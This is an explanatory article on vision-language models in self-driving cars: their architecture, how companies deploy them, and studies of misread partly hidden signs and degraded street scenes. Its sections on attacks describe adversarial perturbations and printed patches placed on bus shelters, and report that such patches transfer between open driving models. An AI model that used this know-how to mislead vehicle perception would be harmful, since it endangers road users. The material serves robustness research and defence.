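# Vision-language models in self-driving cars: hidden signs, ambiguous scenes, deliberate attacks and the defences tried

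## How vision-language models are used in driving, and what can go wrong with what they see

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. It usually consists of an image encoder joined to a language model like those used in chatbots. A user can give it a photograph of a street, ask whether a left turn is allowed, and get a written answer. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM trained to output actions as well, such as a path for a car or the movements of a robot arm. Developers of self-driving cars use both, mainly in the hope of handling situations too rare for a car to learn from recorded driving.

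Earlier self-driving software used separate modules to locate objects, predict their movements, plan a path and steer. Many developers have since moved to end-to-end systems, in which a single neural network maps sensor data to motion and learns largely by imitating human drivers. Developers began using language models in these systems in the 2020s. An early example was EMMA, a research model from the robotaxi company Waymo (2024) that used Google's Gemini to produce trajectories directly from sensor data.

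### From camera frame to answer

Suppose a car is approaching a junction with a stop sign on the right, and its front camera takes one frame. The frame is 1920 by 1080 pixels with three colour values for each pixel, which makes a grid of about 6.2 million numbers between 0 and 255. Nothing in the grid marks which numbers belong to the sign and which belong to the tree behind it.

The image encoder turns this grid into a much shorter series of vectors (lists of numbers). In the common design, the vision transformer, the encoder cuts the image into square tiles, computes a vector for each, and mixes information between tiles, so that the vector for an area of red paint also reflects the post below it and the road beside it. Resolution matters at this stage because later stages cannot recover lettering that is lost here. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*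 (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks in simulation on Dolphins, an open driving model whose encoder takes images of 336 by 336 pixels and cuts them into 576 tiles, each 14 pixels wide. Reducing a frame from 1920 pixels wide to 336 shrinks everything almost sixfold, so a stop sign 80 pixels across ends up 14 pixels across, the width of one tile.

The next component, the projector, converts the encoder's vectors into vectors that the language model can process in the same sequence as words. The conversion is needed because a language model represents each token, a short piece of text, as a vector of a fixed length, and the encoder's vectors differ from these in length and meaning. The projector is often a small two-layer network. OmniDrive, another open driving model, uses a projector of this kind to connect its encoder to the language model LLaMA2-7B, according to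 the comparison in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025). Dolphins instead uses cross-attention, extra layers through which the language model draws on the image vectors while it processes the text.

The language model then generates the answer one token at a time. At each step it computes

p(next token | image vectors, question, answer so far),

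the probability of every possible next token given the three things to the right of the bar. To the question of what the car should do, it might answer that there is a stop sign ahead and that the car should slow down and halt at the line. The image is only one of the inputs to that sentence. A model can write something plausible about a junction with very little help from the picture, on the strength of its language prior, meaning what it expects from its training text and the question alone. A wrong opening clause also makes a wrong continuation more likely, because the model conditions on its own words.

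A VLA extends the sequence to include a trajectory. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes a model that takes images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, writes a short piece of reasoning, and then predicts a trajectory. The order is fixed, and each part depends on all the parts before it. A separate decoder turns the result into 64 waypoints, ten for each second of driving, each with a position and a heading. NVIDIA added the decoder because writing coordinates as text is slow and doesn't account for what a vehicle can physically do. At the stop sign, the model would give the sign as the reason for braking, and the waypoints would get closer together towards the line. But a sign that the model misreads can now affect the steering and braking in two ways, through the image vectors and through the sentence about them.

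### What the model does in the driving system

Vision-language models can also be used outside the car, as teachers for smaller models. When NVIDIA (2026) announced its Alpamayo family in January 2026, it described the models as large teachers that developers would distil into their own software, "rather than running directly in-vehicle". Distillation means training a small model to reproduce the outputs of a large one. Alpamayo 1 had 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Its successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion, and according to NVIDIA 32 billion of them are used for reasoning and 2 billion for drawing the path. A model of that size can also label recordings, which NVIDIA claims shortens the annotation of driving clips from months to days. In Hugging Face's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*, the developers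 also list checking smaller models meant for the car as a use. Working offline removes the time pressure, but errors can still cause harm, because if a teacher consistently mislabels half-hidden signs, the models trained on its outputs will learn to do the same.

Waymo gives its VLM a role closer to that of an adviser. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a system with a fast encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data (lidar measures distance with laser pulses) and a "Driving VLM" that Waymo trained using Gemini and fine-tuned on its own driving data. Both feed a decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectory. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows the same arrangement. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire beside a lane that may be physically clear. A system that reasons only about free space could drive through,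 but the VLM can contribute a signal that prompts the car to turn round or take another route. The full models are too large for a vehicle, so Waymo distils them into smaller ones with a matching structure. A separate onboard layer checks the trajectories they generate.

In other systems the model produces the trajectory or action itself. The Chinese carmaker XPENG began rolling out its second-generation VLA across its range on 22 September 2026, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026). Two months later XPENG (2026) described this VLA as the fast layer of a new architecture, which turns an interpretation of the surroundings into executable actions, with a slower layer above it for vision-language planning. In November 2026, NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduced Alpamayo 2 Edge, a model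 with a 2-billion-parameter backbone intended to run in the vehicle. It goes from camera pixels to a trajectory in 160 to 190 milliseconds on NVIDIA's automotive computer, and writes out its reasoning only when the scene requires it. The January description of Alpamayo as a teacher was therefore out of date within ten months. It was also incomplete from the start, because the 2025 paper had already reported road tests in a car.

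A company can also run a VLA without giving it control of the vehicle. Einride (2026), a Swedish operator of electric and autonomous trucks, plans to test Alpamayo in "shadow mode", where the model runs live and engineers compare its proposed actions with those of the existing planner and human drivers. Einride's safety architecture keeps full control of the truck, and the company plans a live road evaluation for the second half of 2027.

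All of these companies give roughly the same reason for wanting a language model. A system that learns by imitation needs examples, and it has few or none for the "long tail", the many situations that are each very rare, such as a burning car. A language model's training data, drawn from a large part of the internet, includes descriptions of fires, floods, parades and broken traffic lights, which the model might be able to apply to driving. NVIDIA's researchers offer some evidence from *Alpamayo-R1*. With reasoning, its planning accuracy on difficult cases was up to 12% higher than that of a version that output only trajectories, and it left the road 35% less often in simulation.

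KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) reports that a camera-only driving network with 68 million parameters, less than a hundredth of the size of Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, outperformed both in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's own driving simulator. An overall simulator score doesn't show how any of these networks would behave in front of a burning car, but the result does make ordinary driving skill a poor argument for putting a language model in the vehicle. The case for one rests on rare scenes, where evidence is hardest to collect. Waymo's account of the burning vehicle shows what a VLM can do, but it doesn't include how often the VLM has changed a route, or changed it wrongly.

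### Missing, ambiguous and manipulated input

A camera image might mislead a model for several quite different reasons, which discussions of robustness often conflate. A stop sign example helps distinguish them.

When a branch covers half a sign, or mud on the lens covers all of it, no analysis of that frame can restore the occluded detail. The system has to identify the sign from other evidence, which might be the next frame a few metres on, a map, another camera, or a stop sign's octagonal outline still visible around the leaves.

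A scene can be ambiguous even when the camera records it perfectly. For example, a stop sign may lie face up on the bed of a pickup truck, or a road worker may hold one loosely at his side, half turned towards the traffic. Such scenes can be interpreted in more than one way, and each interpretation calls for different driving. A sharper image would not help much, but knowledge of how roadworks operate might, and a VLM should be good at applying that kind of knowledge.

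An attack differs from natural obstruction, such as a branch covering a sign, because somebody has chosen the input to cause an error. The sign may be in full view, and a passer-by may notice an odd sticker or nothing at all. The attacker tries many patterns and keeps the most damaging, so a model that reads 95% of randomly obscured signs correctly could still fail on nearly every sign an attacker has prepared.

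Occlusion, ambiguity and attack can overlap in real cases. A speed limit sign with its first digit covered is ambiguous because of the occlusion, and a vandal can deliberately hang a branch over a sign. The distinction still matters when choosing a remedy. If a model is well calibrated (its confidence matches how often it is right), mud on the lens should lower its confidence, and the car could then move to a minimal risk condition, a stable and safe stop. But an attacker can aim for an error that the model makes with high confidence, which would not trigger a low-confidence alarm.

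### How researchers describe an attack

Write I for the clean image, as a grid of colour values, and I′ for the image that the model receives. A bounded adversarial perturbation has the form

I′ = I + d, with ‖d‖ ≤ e.

Here d is a grid of the same shape as I and holds the change to each colour value. The norm ‖d‖ measures the size of the whole change, and e is the largest size the attacker is allowed. Researchers often use the largest change to any one value as the norm. With this norm and e set to 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, no value changes by more than about 3% of the range, and a person would hardly see the difference.

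Such a small change can matter because it is applied to so many values, 6.2 million in the frame above. Each change shifts the model's output slightly, and the attacker chooses whether to make each value brighter or darker so that the shifts add up. Random noise of the same strength pushes the output in all directions and mostly cancels out. To apply d exactly, however, an attacker needs access to the image data between the camera and the model, which is hard to get in a moving car. Researchers use bounded perturbations mostly as a severe test and as training material.

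An adversarial patch needs no such access, because the attacker can print it. Its formula is

I′ = (1 − M) I + M p,

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. M is a mask that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else, and p is the pattern. Where M is 0 the formula returns the original image, and where M is 1 it returns the pattern. The colours in p can differ from the original as much as a printer allows; the restriction falls on the area that M covers. In the simulated crosswalk scene of Fernandez and colleagues, the patch occupied the advertising panel of a bus shelter and took up about 5 to 7% of the image width when the car was 10 metres from the crossing. It covered neither the pedestrian nor the road. The formula also simplifies the street, where the car views the printed pattern from changing distances and angles and in changing light, and a patch has to survive all of that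 to be of any use.

Natural damage to an image can take almost the same form as a patch attack. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a dirty lens using a mask M made of two to four randomly placed ellipses, with a heavily blurred copy of the image in place of p in the patch formula. The difference is that an attacker searches for the patch contents that do the most harm.

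How well an attacker can search for image changes that cause errors depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how to change each pixel to increase the error. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and see the answers, so they must find useful changes by trial and error. Fernandez and colleagues chose the black-box setting because they considered it the realistic one for production systems, whose makers keep the internals private.

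An attacker may not even be able to query the right model, since manufacturers rarely disclose which one a car runs. The attacker can then make a patch against an available model and rely on transfer, meaning that an attack made against one model also works on another. In a 2025 study, Fernandez and colleagues made patches for three open models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, and tested each patch on the other two. They measured success relative to the patch's effect on the model it was made for, so a rate of 0.8 means the patch kept four fifths of that effect. The rates ranged from 0.73 to 0.91, with averages of 0.815 at the crosswalk and 0.833 on a highway.

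The study attributes much of this transfer of patches between models to similar image encoders. That explanation rests on only three models, and Dolphins (0.82) and OmniDrive (0.81) score almost the same for vulnerability to other models' patches, although OmniDrive's different encoder supposedly isolates it. The evidence that patches transfer is stronger than the evidence for why they do. In this test, at least, keeping the model secret or running different models in different fleets would have protected a car very little.

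### Answering questions and driving

The easiest way to test a driving VLM is to show it a fixed image, ask a question and mark the answer. Mammen and colleagues, for example, used 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on French driving theory tests. Such tests can cover many scenes and isolate a single fault, such as a misread sign, but they don't show whether the fault would have changed how the car drove.

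Developers can also score a trajectory against a recording. NVIDIA reports that Alpamayo 2 Super has an error of 0.911 metres over 6.4 seconds on 1,434 difficult samples. Evaluators let the model propose six paths, measure each one's average distance from the path the recorded car took, and keep the smallest. This is generous, because a car on the road has to commit to one path before anyone knows which was best. Scoring against a recording is an open-loop test, like question answering, because the model's output doesn't change the next image.

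In a closed-loop test, the model's output moves the vehicle, which changes what the model sees next. According to NVIDIA, AlpaSim repeatedly renders a view, passes it to the model, carries out the model's action and renders the resulting view, and it can include other road users who react. A model can do better or worse in this kind of test than in one without feedback. A small steering error may put the car at an angle that its training data never contained, where the next error is larger. Or the model may miss a stop sign in one frame but read it correctly in the next, so the car still stops in time. Delay also affects the result if the simulator models it. A car at 50 km/h travels about 2.6 metres in 190 milliseconds, and a written quiz does not measure the effect of that delay.

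Fernandez and colleagues ran their patch experiments in a driving simulator and call them closed-loop. But they captured sequences of frames, passed these to the models and counted the frames in which a model recommended the unsafe action. This measure is closer to a question-answering result than to a count of collisions.

The choice of models limits the published evidence even more than the choice of test. Driving companies have traditionally kept their weights closed, as KE:SAI points out, so outside researchers work with what they can download. Fernandez and colleagues started with more than 20 VLM designs for driving and ended with three, because they required public code and camera-only input. Two of the three rest on language models from 2023. Mammen and colleagues used only models of 10 billion parameters or fewer, because cars have limited computing power. They included Alpamayo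 1.5, which is about as close to an industrial system as outsiders can get, but they tested its answers to questions, not its driving. Other researchers use commercial chat models, often versions that have since been replaced by newer ones.

Most published tests use small open models or older commercial ones, not the software in cars on the road. A Waymo robotaxi has lidar and radar as well as cameras, and a separate check on every trajectory. Any of these might catch a mistake that a VLM would make working alone with a single camera. Outsiders cannot measure how often that would happen, so they cannot infer a crash rate from a laboratory failure rate.

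## Partly hidden traffic signs: a test on thirty British signs

Occlusion is the easiest of these problems to reproduce in a laboratory. A researcher can cover a known share of a picture of a sign, ask a model what the sign means, and check the answer against the meaning fixed by traffic law. Noe, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran this test on 30 UK traffic signs with GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024. They mainly wanted to study how to mark AI systems' answers in legal settings, and chose signs as a convenient case, but their test also shows in detail how a general-purpose VLM performs when part of a sign is hidden.

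### Covering the signs and marking the answers

The thirty signs included regulatory, warning and direction signs. The researchers kept each original as the 100% case and made copies with 80%, 70%, 50%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the sign still visible. They covered the rest either with an opaque rectangle at a random position, to imitate a tree, pedestrian or vehicle beside the sign, or with a rectangle that extended upwards from the bottom edge, to imitate a vehicle directly in front. Each sign therefore had 13 versions, one complete and six for each kind of covering, which makes 390 images.

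GPT-4o interpreted each of the 390 images three times under each of four set-ups, producing 4,680 answers. The plain prompt asked for a description in a single call. The chain-of-thought prompt had the model write out its reasoning step by step before answering. The "chain-of-inference" prompt, the researchers' own variant, had the model describe the sign's appearance, then identify its rule, then explain how the rule applies. The multi-agent set-up used one call to the model for the image, another for text and symbols, and a third to combine the results.

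GPT-4o also marked the answers against reference descriptions that two of the authors had written. As a quality judge, it scored each answer from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and relevance. As a strict judge, it gave only a yes or no on whether the answer meant the same as the reference.

| Set-up | Mean quality score (0–10) | Share accepted by the strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step | 5.33 | 23.4% |
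| Plain prompt | 4.94 | 22.1% |
| Chain-of-inference | 4.72 | 27.9% |
| Multi-agent | 3.41 | 7.8% |

These averages cover all seven visibility levels, including images with almost nothing left to read, so low figures are expected. The differences between the set-ups are more informative. Splitting the task across several calls clearly made results worse, and the multi-agent set-up came last at every visibility level. Mistakes in an early description may have carried through to the final answer, but the study did not test this. Whether extra reasoning helped depends on the measure. The step-by-step prompt had the best quality score, while the chain-of-inference prompt scored below the plain one for quality but matched the reference most often.

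Scores depended on the position of the covering as well as its size. When the rectangle rose from the bottom, scores fell gradually, because the text and symbols that distinguish one sign from another are often in the upper part. On a no-stopping sign shown in the paper, the hours of the restriction stay visible until only about 30% of the sign is left. A randomly placed rectangle can hide the hours much sooner, and scores dropped more steeply between full view and 50% when the placement was random. The percentage of a sign still visible is therefore at best a rough guide to how much of its meaning can still be read.

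### High scores for badly hidden signs

The main finding is that the strict judge rejected 373 answers, or 8% of the total, that the other judge had scored above 7 for quality. It accepted only 28 answers that the other judge had scored below 5.

The strict judge rejected high-scoring answers most often at 80% visibility, measured as a share of all answers. But high scores were common at that level, so Noe and colleagues also calculated the share of high-scoring answers that the judge rejected at each level. The table gives their counts and the total number of answers at each level, which follows from the test's design.

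| Share of sign visible | Answers | Scored above 7 | Of those, rejected | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 360 | 217 | 47 | 21.7% |
| 80% | 720 | 319 | 102 | 32.0% |
| 70% | 720 | 283 | 78 | 27.6% |
| 50% | 720 | 205 | 56 | 27.3% |
| 30% | 720 | 54 | 34 | 63.0% |
| 20% | 720 | 66 | 36 | 54.5% |
| 10% | 720 | 37 | 20 | 54.1% |

Full visibility has half as many answers as the other levels because the two kinds of covering share the same uncovered image, so its raw counts are not comparable with those below. With a little covering, the proportion of high scores falls from 60% to 44%, even though their number rises from 217 to 319. The sharpest change comes between 50% and 30% visibility, where the proportion of high scores drops from 28% to under 8% and the rejection rate more than doubles.

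The bottom three rows are based on few answers, and those answers are not independent because a single sign can contribute up to 24 of them to one row. The difference between 63% and 54% is therefore too uncertain to interpret. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is more credible. At 50% visibility and above, the strict judge rejected 283 of 1,024 high-scoring answers (28%), compared with 90 of 157 (57%) at 30% and below.

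The quality judge overrated a smaller share of the bad answers when less of the sign was visible. At full visibility, the strict judge rejected at most 190 answers, and the quality judge had scored 47 of those, about a quarter, above 7. At 10% visibility, the strict judge rejected most of the 720 answers, and the quality judge had scored only 20 of those, or 3 to 4%, above 7. But good answers had become so scarce that the overrated ones outnumbered them. Similarly, a medical test that is rarely wrong can produce more false alarms than correct positive results when very few people have the disease.

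This is a warning for anyone who uses a language model to mark driving answers, because a high mark is least reliable on the images where a tester most needs to rely on it. The score doesn't measure how often GPT-4o was confidently wrong, because GPT-4o was not asked how sure it was, and the judge compared its answers with a reference description, which a car on the road does not have.

A rejection also doesn't always mean that the answer was wrong. The paper's first author marked 49 of the answers by hand, without seeing the judges' marks. These marks correlated closely with the quality judge's (0.81), but the strict judge agreed with the author on only 32 answers and rejected 17 that the author accepted. In one example, the reference tells drivers to slow down enough to be able to stop immediately, while the model's answer says to reduce speed and proceed with caution. A person may well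 treat these as the same advice, but a car's planner would need the stronger version.

The test is strict about wording at every visibility level, so strictness cannot easily explain the whole rise in rejections. It might explain part of it, because a model that sees less of the sign may write a more general description, which fails the strict test without being false. The hand-marked sample is too small to show how much of the rise comes from vague answers and how much from wrong ones.

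### A speed limit with a hidden digit

Any model would fail in some of these cases. Suppose a parked van hides the first digit of a speed limit sign, so the camera sees only the final 0. Suppose also that, on roads like this one, 60% of such signs are 30s, 30% are 20s and 10% are 40s (these figures are invented). All three signs then produce the same pixels, so a model that has only those pixels must treat them alike.

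If it always answers 30, it will be right 60% of the time. It could also vary its answer, choosing 30 with probability a, 20 with probability b and 40 with probability c. Its accuracy would then be

0.6a + 0.3b + 0.1c, where a + b + c = 1,

and this is largest when a = 1. Guessing in proportion to the odds, for example, gives 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01, or 46%. No reader of those pixels alone can do better than 60%. A larger model or a longer chain of reasoning might learn the local odds more accurately and so get closer to the ceiling, but neither can raise it.

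An answer of "30" also doesn't show how the model arrived at it. The model may have read a 3, or it may have relied on its language prior and named the most common limit. A more useful answer would separate what is visible from what is likely: there is a speed limit sign ahead, its last digit is 0 and its first digit is hidden, and the limit has a 60% chance of being 30, a 30% chance of being 20 and a 10% chance of being 40. A planner could use these probabilities to choose a speed. The car would be speeding in 30% of cases at 30 and in 90% at 40, but in none at 20. The legally safest speed is therefore 20, even though 30 is the most likely limit. The car could stay at 20 until it had better evidence, although it would be driving slower than necessary 70% of the time.

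In the hand-marked sample in *Beyond Accuracy*, a wrong but reasonable guess earned 3 or 4 points, while a refusal to answer earned 0. Tuning a model to this scale would train it to guess. VLMs can produce an answer of "uncertain" instead. In one example from *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026), the centre of the view was blocked at a junction, and the model's decision was "UNCERTAIN", with the blocked view as the stated reason.

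A map can take the car past the 60% ceiling. Imagine that it gives the limit as 20, and that such maps are right 90% of the time, with their errors split evenly between the other two limits. Multiplying the local odds by the chance that the map would show 20 in each case gives

- limit of 20: 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27
- limit of 30: 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03
- limit of 40: 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005

Dividing each by their sum, 0.305, gives a probability of 89% for a 20 limit, 10% for 30 and below 2% for 40. The best answer has changed to 20, and it will be right far more often. The weakness of this calculation is that it assumes the map is right 90% of the time everywhere. The map may be wrong almost every time at roadworks with a temporary limit, which are places where the sign matters most.

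An earlier frame can also help. If the camera caught the rounded top of the first digit before the van got in the way, the digit cannot be a 4. The probabilities become 67% for 30 and 33% for 20, so the limit is still uncertain. Combined with the map, the same glimpse would put the probability of 20 at 90%. Twenty more frames with the van covering the same part of the sign would add nothing, because the first digit is hidden in all of them.

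*Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a non-VLM system from the chip maker Qualcomm that supplies some of the missing parts of a useful answer. It uses a camera and lidar to find signs up to 200 metres away, follows them from frame to frame, and labels how much of each one is hidden, in steps of 25%. A separate label records whether the sign's face is readable, unreadable or turned away from the car.

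On a difficult set of Qualcomm's own recordings, with frequent occlusions, the detector found 73% of signs when it worked one frame at a time. Following signs across frames raised this to only 74%, but also cut false detections. Two standard tracking methods did worse than no tracking, at 68% and 69%. These figures measure finding signs, which is easier than reading them, so they don't show how often an earlier frame would recover a lost digit.

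Lazar and colleagues suggest that the rest of the driving software can use the labels to ignore unreadable signs. In the example of the van, the car would then lose the information that a speed limit applies and that it ends in 0, and would have no reason to slow down or check the map. An "unreadable" label would be more useful as a prompt to look for other evidence.

### From test images to the road

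The images in *Beyond Accuracy* are simpler than what a car's camera records. Each contains one sign, and the covering is a solid rectangle with sharp edges. On a real street, foliage has gaps and moves in the wind, mud blurs the parts of a sign it does not hide, and the sign may be small and at an angle. But the images also leave out the street, nearby signs and the frames before and after, any of which could help identify the sign. The error rates could therefore be higher or lower than on real roads, and the study does not show which.

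The marking has weaknesses too, most of which Noe and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-4o produced the answers and marked them in both roles, and language models tend to favour their own output. The strict judge measures agreement with the researchers' paraphrases of the legal text, not with the text itself. The person who checked the judges also wrote the rubric. A judge from another model family and some independent annotators would make the results much easier to trust.

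The findings are limited because the study tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A newer model could plausibly do much better at 80% or 70% visibility, where GPT-4o made many mistakes even though most of the sign remained visible. There is less room for improvement at 10%, since many of the images will have lost the detail that distinguishes one sign from another. The researchers suggest testing GPT-5 and open VLMs next.

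Other sign tests help show how much a model's score depends on the question. Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test*, introduced DriveQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that includes 220 types of US sign placed in simulated streets. GPT-4o, which did so poorly under the strict marking, scored 94.1% on the signs. But in most multiple-choice questions the wrong options are quite different signs, which a model can eliminate by colour or shape. When Wei and colleagues took the wrong options from the same category as the right one, so that if the right answer was a number the wrong ones were numbers too, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 79.4%.

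That result matters for signs with a hidden digit because, in an easy multiple-choice question, a model could identify a speed limit sign by its outline and choose the right answer with the number covered. The score would not show that the model had missed the number. Only the harder version tests whether it can read the number, which determines how fast the car should go. DriveQA also includes 1,303 real street photographs, some with partly hidden signs. GPT-4o scored 84.7% on these photographs, but the paper does not give a separate score for the partly hidden signs.

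A much larger benchmark, TS-1M, has more than a million images from around the world, covering 454 categories of sign. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare conventional image classifiers with vision-language models. CLIP, which scores how well an image matches each of a list of captions and does not write text, did best overall. After training on the dataset, CLIP identified 95.3% of the test images correctly, and LLaVA, a VLM that writes its answer, identified 94.1% with a comparable prompt. Without that training, CLIP, LLaVA and a related model called BLIP identified between about 7% and 18%, depending on the model and the prompt. LLaVA may have scored low partly because it had to produce the dataset's own name for each sign.

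The "low-clarity" test set in TS-1M consists of images smaller than 30 by 30 pixels, the kind a camera records from far away. CLIP scored 93.1% on them and LLaVA 89.3%. A small image loses fine detail everywhere but usually keeps the sign's colour, outline and rough symbol, whereas a covering removes one part completely and leaves the rest sharp. A good score on small signs is therefore weak evidence that a model can read a sign with a covered digit. These scores also overstate the models' performance because common signs dominate the average. When Zhao and colleagues gave every category equal weight, LLaVA's score fell to 75.3%.

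In a field experiment from the same paper, a test vehicle drove 1.4 kilometres of university roads and placed 34 signs on a three-dimensional map. CLIP named the signs and LLaVA wrote out the rule for each. The researchers list these outputs but report no accuracy figure, so the drive shows that the parts can work together but not how reliably they do so.

Newer open models have also had trouble with signs in full view. *SignReasoner* (2026) tests several on complex signs, such as direction boards and lane notices. Among those without special training, InternVL3-78B did best, describing 68.0% of the signs correctly, while smaller models were closer to half. The covering therefore probably didn't cause every poor answer in *Beyond Accuracy*. Even with nothing hidden, 40% of GPT-4o's answers there scored 7 or less, although the weak multi-agent set-up accounts for some of them.

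## Street scenes with parts hidden or degraded: invented objects, missed people and unstable safety judgements

A model's description of a whole street scene is harder to score than its reading of a single sign, because there is no legal text to compare it with. The model can include objects that are not there, leave out objects that are, or list everything correctly and still wrongly conclude that the way ahead is clear. *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, by Guo Cheng and Huang Li, counts these errors separately.

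Cheng and Li took their images from Cityscapes, a public set of street photographs in which people have labelled every pixel with a class such as road, car or person. They made nine damaged copies of each image: three with different strengths of motion blur, three with different levels of darkness, and three with opaque rectangles covering about 8, 15 or 25% of the view at random positions. CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP, picked the most likely objects from a list. Qwen2-VL, an open VLM from 2024, wrote free text, which the researchers searched for keywords.

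### Three measures and one junction

For image i, let G be the set of object classes really in the scene, C the safety-critical classes among them (such as pedestrians, cyclists and traffic signs), and V the classes that the model mentions. Let a be the reference answer to whether it is safe to proceed, and s the model's answer. With N images, the measures are

- hallucination rate = (1/N) Σ |V \ G| / |V|
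- critical omission rate = (1/N) Σ 1(C ⊄ V)
- safety misinterpretation rate = (1/N) Σ 1(s ≠ a)

V \ G is the set of classes that the model mentions but the scene lacks, and 1(…) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The first measure is the average share of invented objects. The second is stricter, because a single missing critical class makes the image a failure.

As an illustration outside the main test, a commercial GPT model described all ten versions of a scene in which cyclists and pedestrians cross a junction in front of the car at a red light. In nine versions, it reported the red light and answered that proceeding was unsafe. In the tenth, the blocked view mentioned earlier with the largest rectangle across the centre, it answered "uncertain", though its description still included cyclists, pedestrians and signs.

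Everything in the description was there, so this image would add 0/3 to the hallucination sum. If the model had also invented a bus, the image would have added 1/4. The description doesn't name the traffic light, which on its own would make the image a critical omission, but the model did report a traffic light when asked yes-or-no questions about each kind of object. Cheng and Li use both kinds of answer for the omission rate without explaining how they combine them, so it's unclear whether this image counts. The model's safety answer, "uncertain", differs from the reference answer, "unsafe", so the image is a safety misinterpretation, although doubt is a reasonable response to a blocked view. The omission measure also compares answers with the uncovered scene, so if a rectangle completely hides the only pedestrian, even an accurate description of what is visible fails.

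Cheng and Li count every non-committal answer to a safety question as a failure. They accept that uncertainty may prevent confident mistakes, but argue that a vehicle needs a judgement it can act on. A planner can act on "uncertain", though, by slowing down. Suppose that a wrong "safe" costs 10 units of harm, a wrong "unsafe" costs 2 because the car stops for nothing, and "uncertain" costs 1 because the car slows (all three figures are invented). If the chance of danger is p, the expected costs are

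safe: 10p, unsafe: 2(1 − p), uncertain: 1.

"Uncertain" is the answer with the lowest expected loss whenever p is between 10% and 50%. Cheng and Li's rule penalises it as much as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing, as the marking scale in *Beyond Accuracy* did. Counting wrong "safe" answers, wrong "unsafe" answers and non-answers separately would avoid this.

### How the damage changed the scores

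The table gives the first two measures for clean images and some of the damaged ones.

| Image | CLIP: invented / omitted | SigLIP: invented / omitted | Qwen2-VL: invented / omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17% / 94% | 10% / 92% | 12% / 72% |
| 8% covered | 11% / 80% | 8% / 88% | 8% / 74% |
| 15% covered | 9% / 84% | 7% / 84% | 7% / 84% |
| 25% covered | 12% / 84% | 6% / 78% | 9% / 78% |
| Strongest blur | 23% / 96% | 13% / 86% | 17% / 86% |
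| Darkest | 22% / 94% | 12% / 86% | 15% / 70% |

All three models invented fewer objects when a rectangle covered part of the view. CLIP and SigLIP also omitted critical classes less often, while Qwen2-VL omitted them more often. The paper does not explain the decreases. Blur led to more invented objects than covering did, and to Qwen2-VL's highest omission rate.

Omission rates were already so high on clean images that damaging the images could raise them only a little. The list format may be part of the cause. A model allowed to pick only a few objects will omit some whenever a busy street has more critical classes than it has picks, even if it recognises them all.

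Cheng and Li do not state how many images they used, but 69 of the 70 omission, safety and answer-parsing rates in their tables are multiples of 0.02, as they would be with 50 images per condition. If they did use 50, Qwen2-VL's rise from 72% to 78% with a quarter of the view covered is a difference of three images.

The safety judgements changed more, and were sometimes more accurate on degraded images. CLIP was wrong on 58% of clean images and 78% of the darkest ones, but on only 24% with medium blur and 32% with a quarter of the view covered. Blur is unlikely to have helped CLIP see danger. If most of the reference answers were "unsafe", a model that leaned towards "unsafe" for any strange-looking picture would score better without understanding more of the scene. Cheng and Li also interpret the drop in errors as instability. SigLIP did worse when a quarter of the view was covered, with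 errors rising from 80% on clean images to 88%.

Qwen2-VL had an error rate of 98% to 100% in every condition, including clean images. This is mostly because answers were marked wrong when the researchers' software could not extract a decision from them, and it could do so for only 4% of the model's answers on clean images. Assuming 50 images per condition, the software extracted about 60 decisions across the ten conditions. Three of these matched the reference, while random guessing would have matched about 30. Either the model nearly always gave one answer while the references nearly always gave the other, or something went wrong in the marking.

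### Do segmentation scores predict these failures?

Developers often judge a car's vision by semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. The usual score for each class is intersection over union, the number of pixels that the network and the human labels both assign to the class divided by the number that either assigns to it. The average over all classes is called mIoU. Cheng and Li argue that mIoU is a poor guide to whether a VLM will describe a scene reliably, because it can stay high when the network labels large areas of road and building correctly but misses a small pedestrian.

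Cheng and Li tested three segmentation networks. For one of them, DeepLabV3+, mIoU fell from 77% on clean images to 41% with a quarter of the image covered, 43% in the strongest blur and 26% in the dark. They describe the degradation as moderate, which fits the mild damage better than the severe damage. In the darkest images, four of the 19 classes scored 3% or less.

If segmentation quality predicted VLM errors well, error rates would rise as mIoU fell, giving a correlation near −1. Cheng and Li report weak and inconsistent correlations, with a moderate negative one for critical omissions. Their tables do not show that moderate negative correlation. Across the ten conditions, the correlation between DeepLabV3+'s mIoU and the omission rate is 0.06 for CLIP, −0.11 for Qwen2-VL and 0.67 for SigLIP, which tended to omit fewer critical objects when segmentation was worse.

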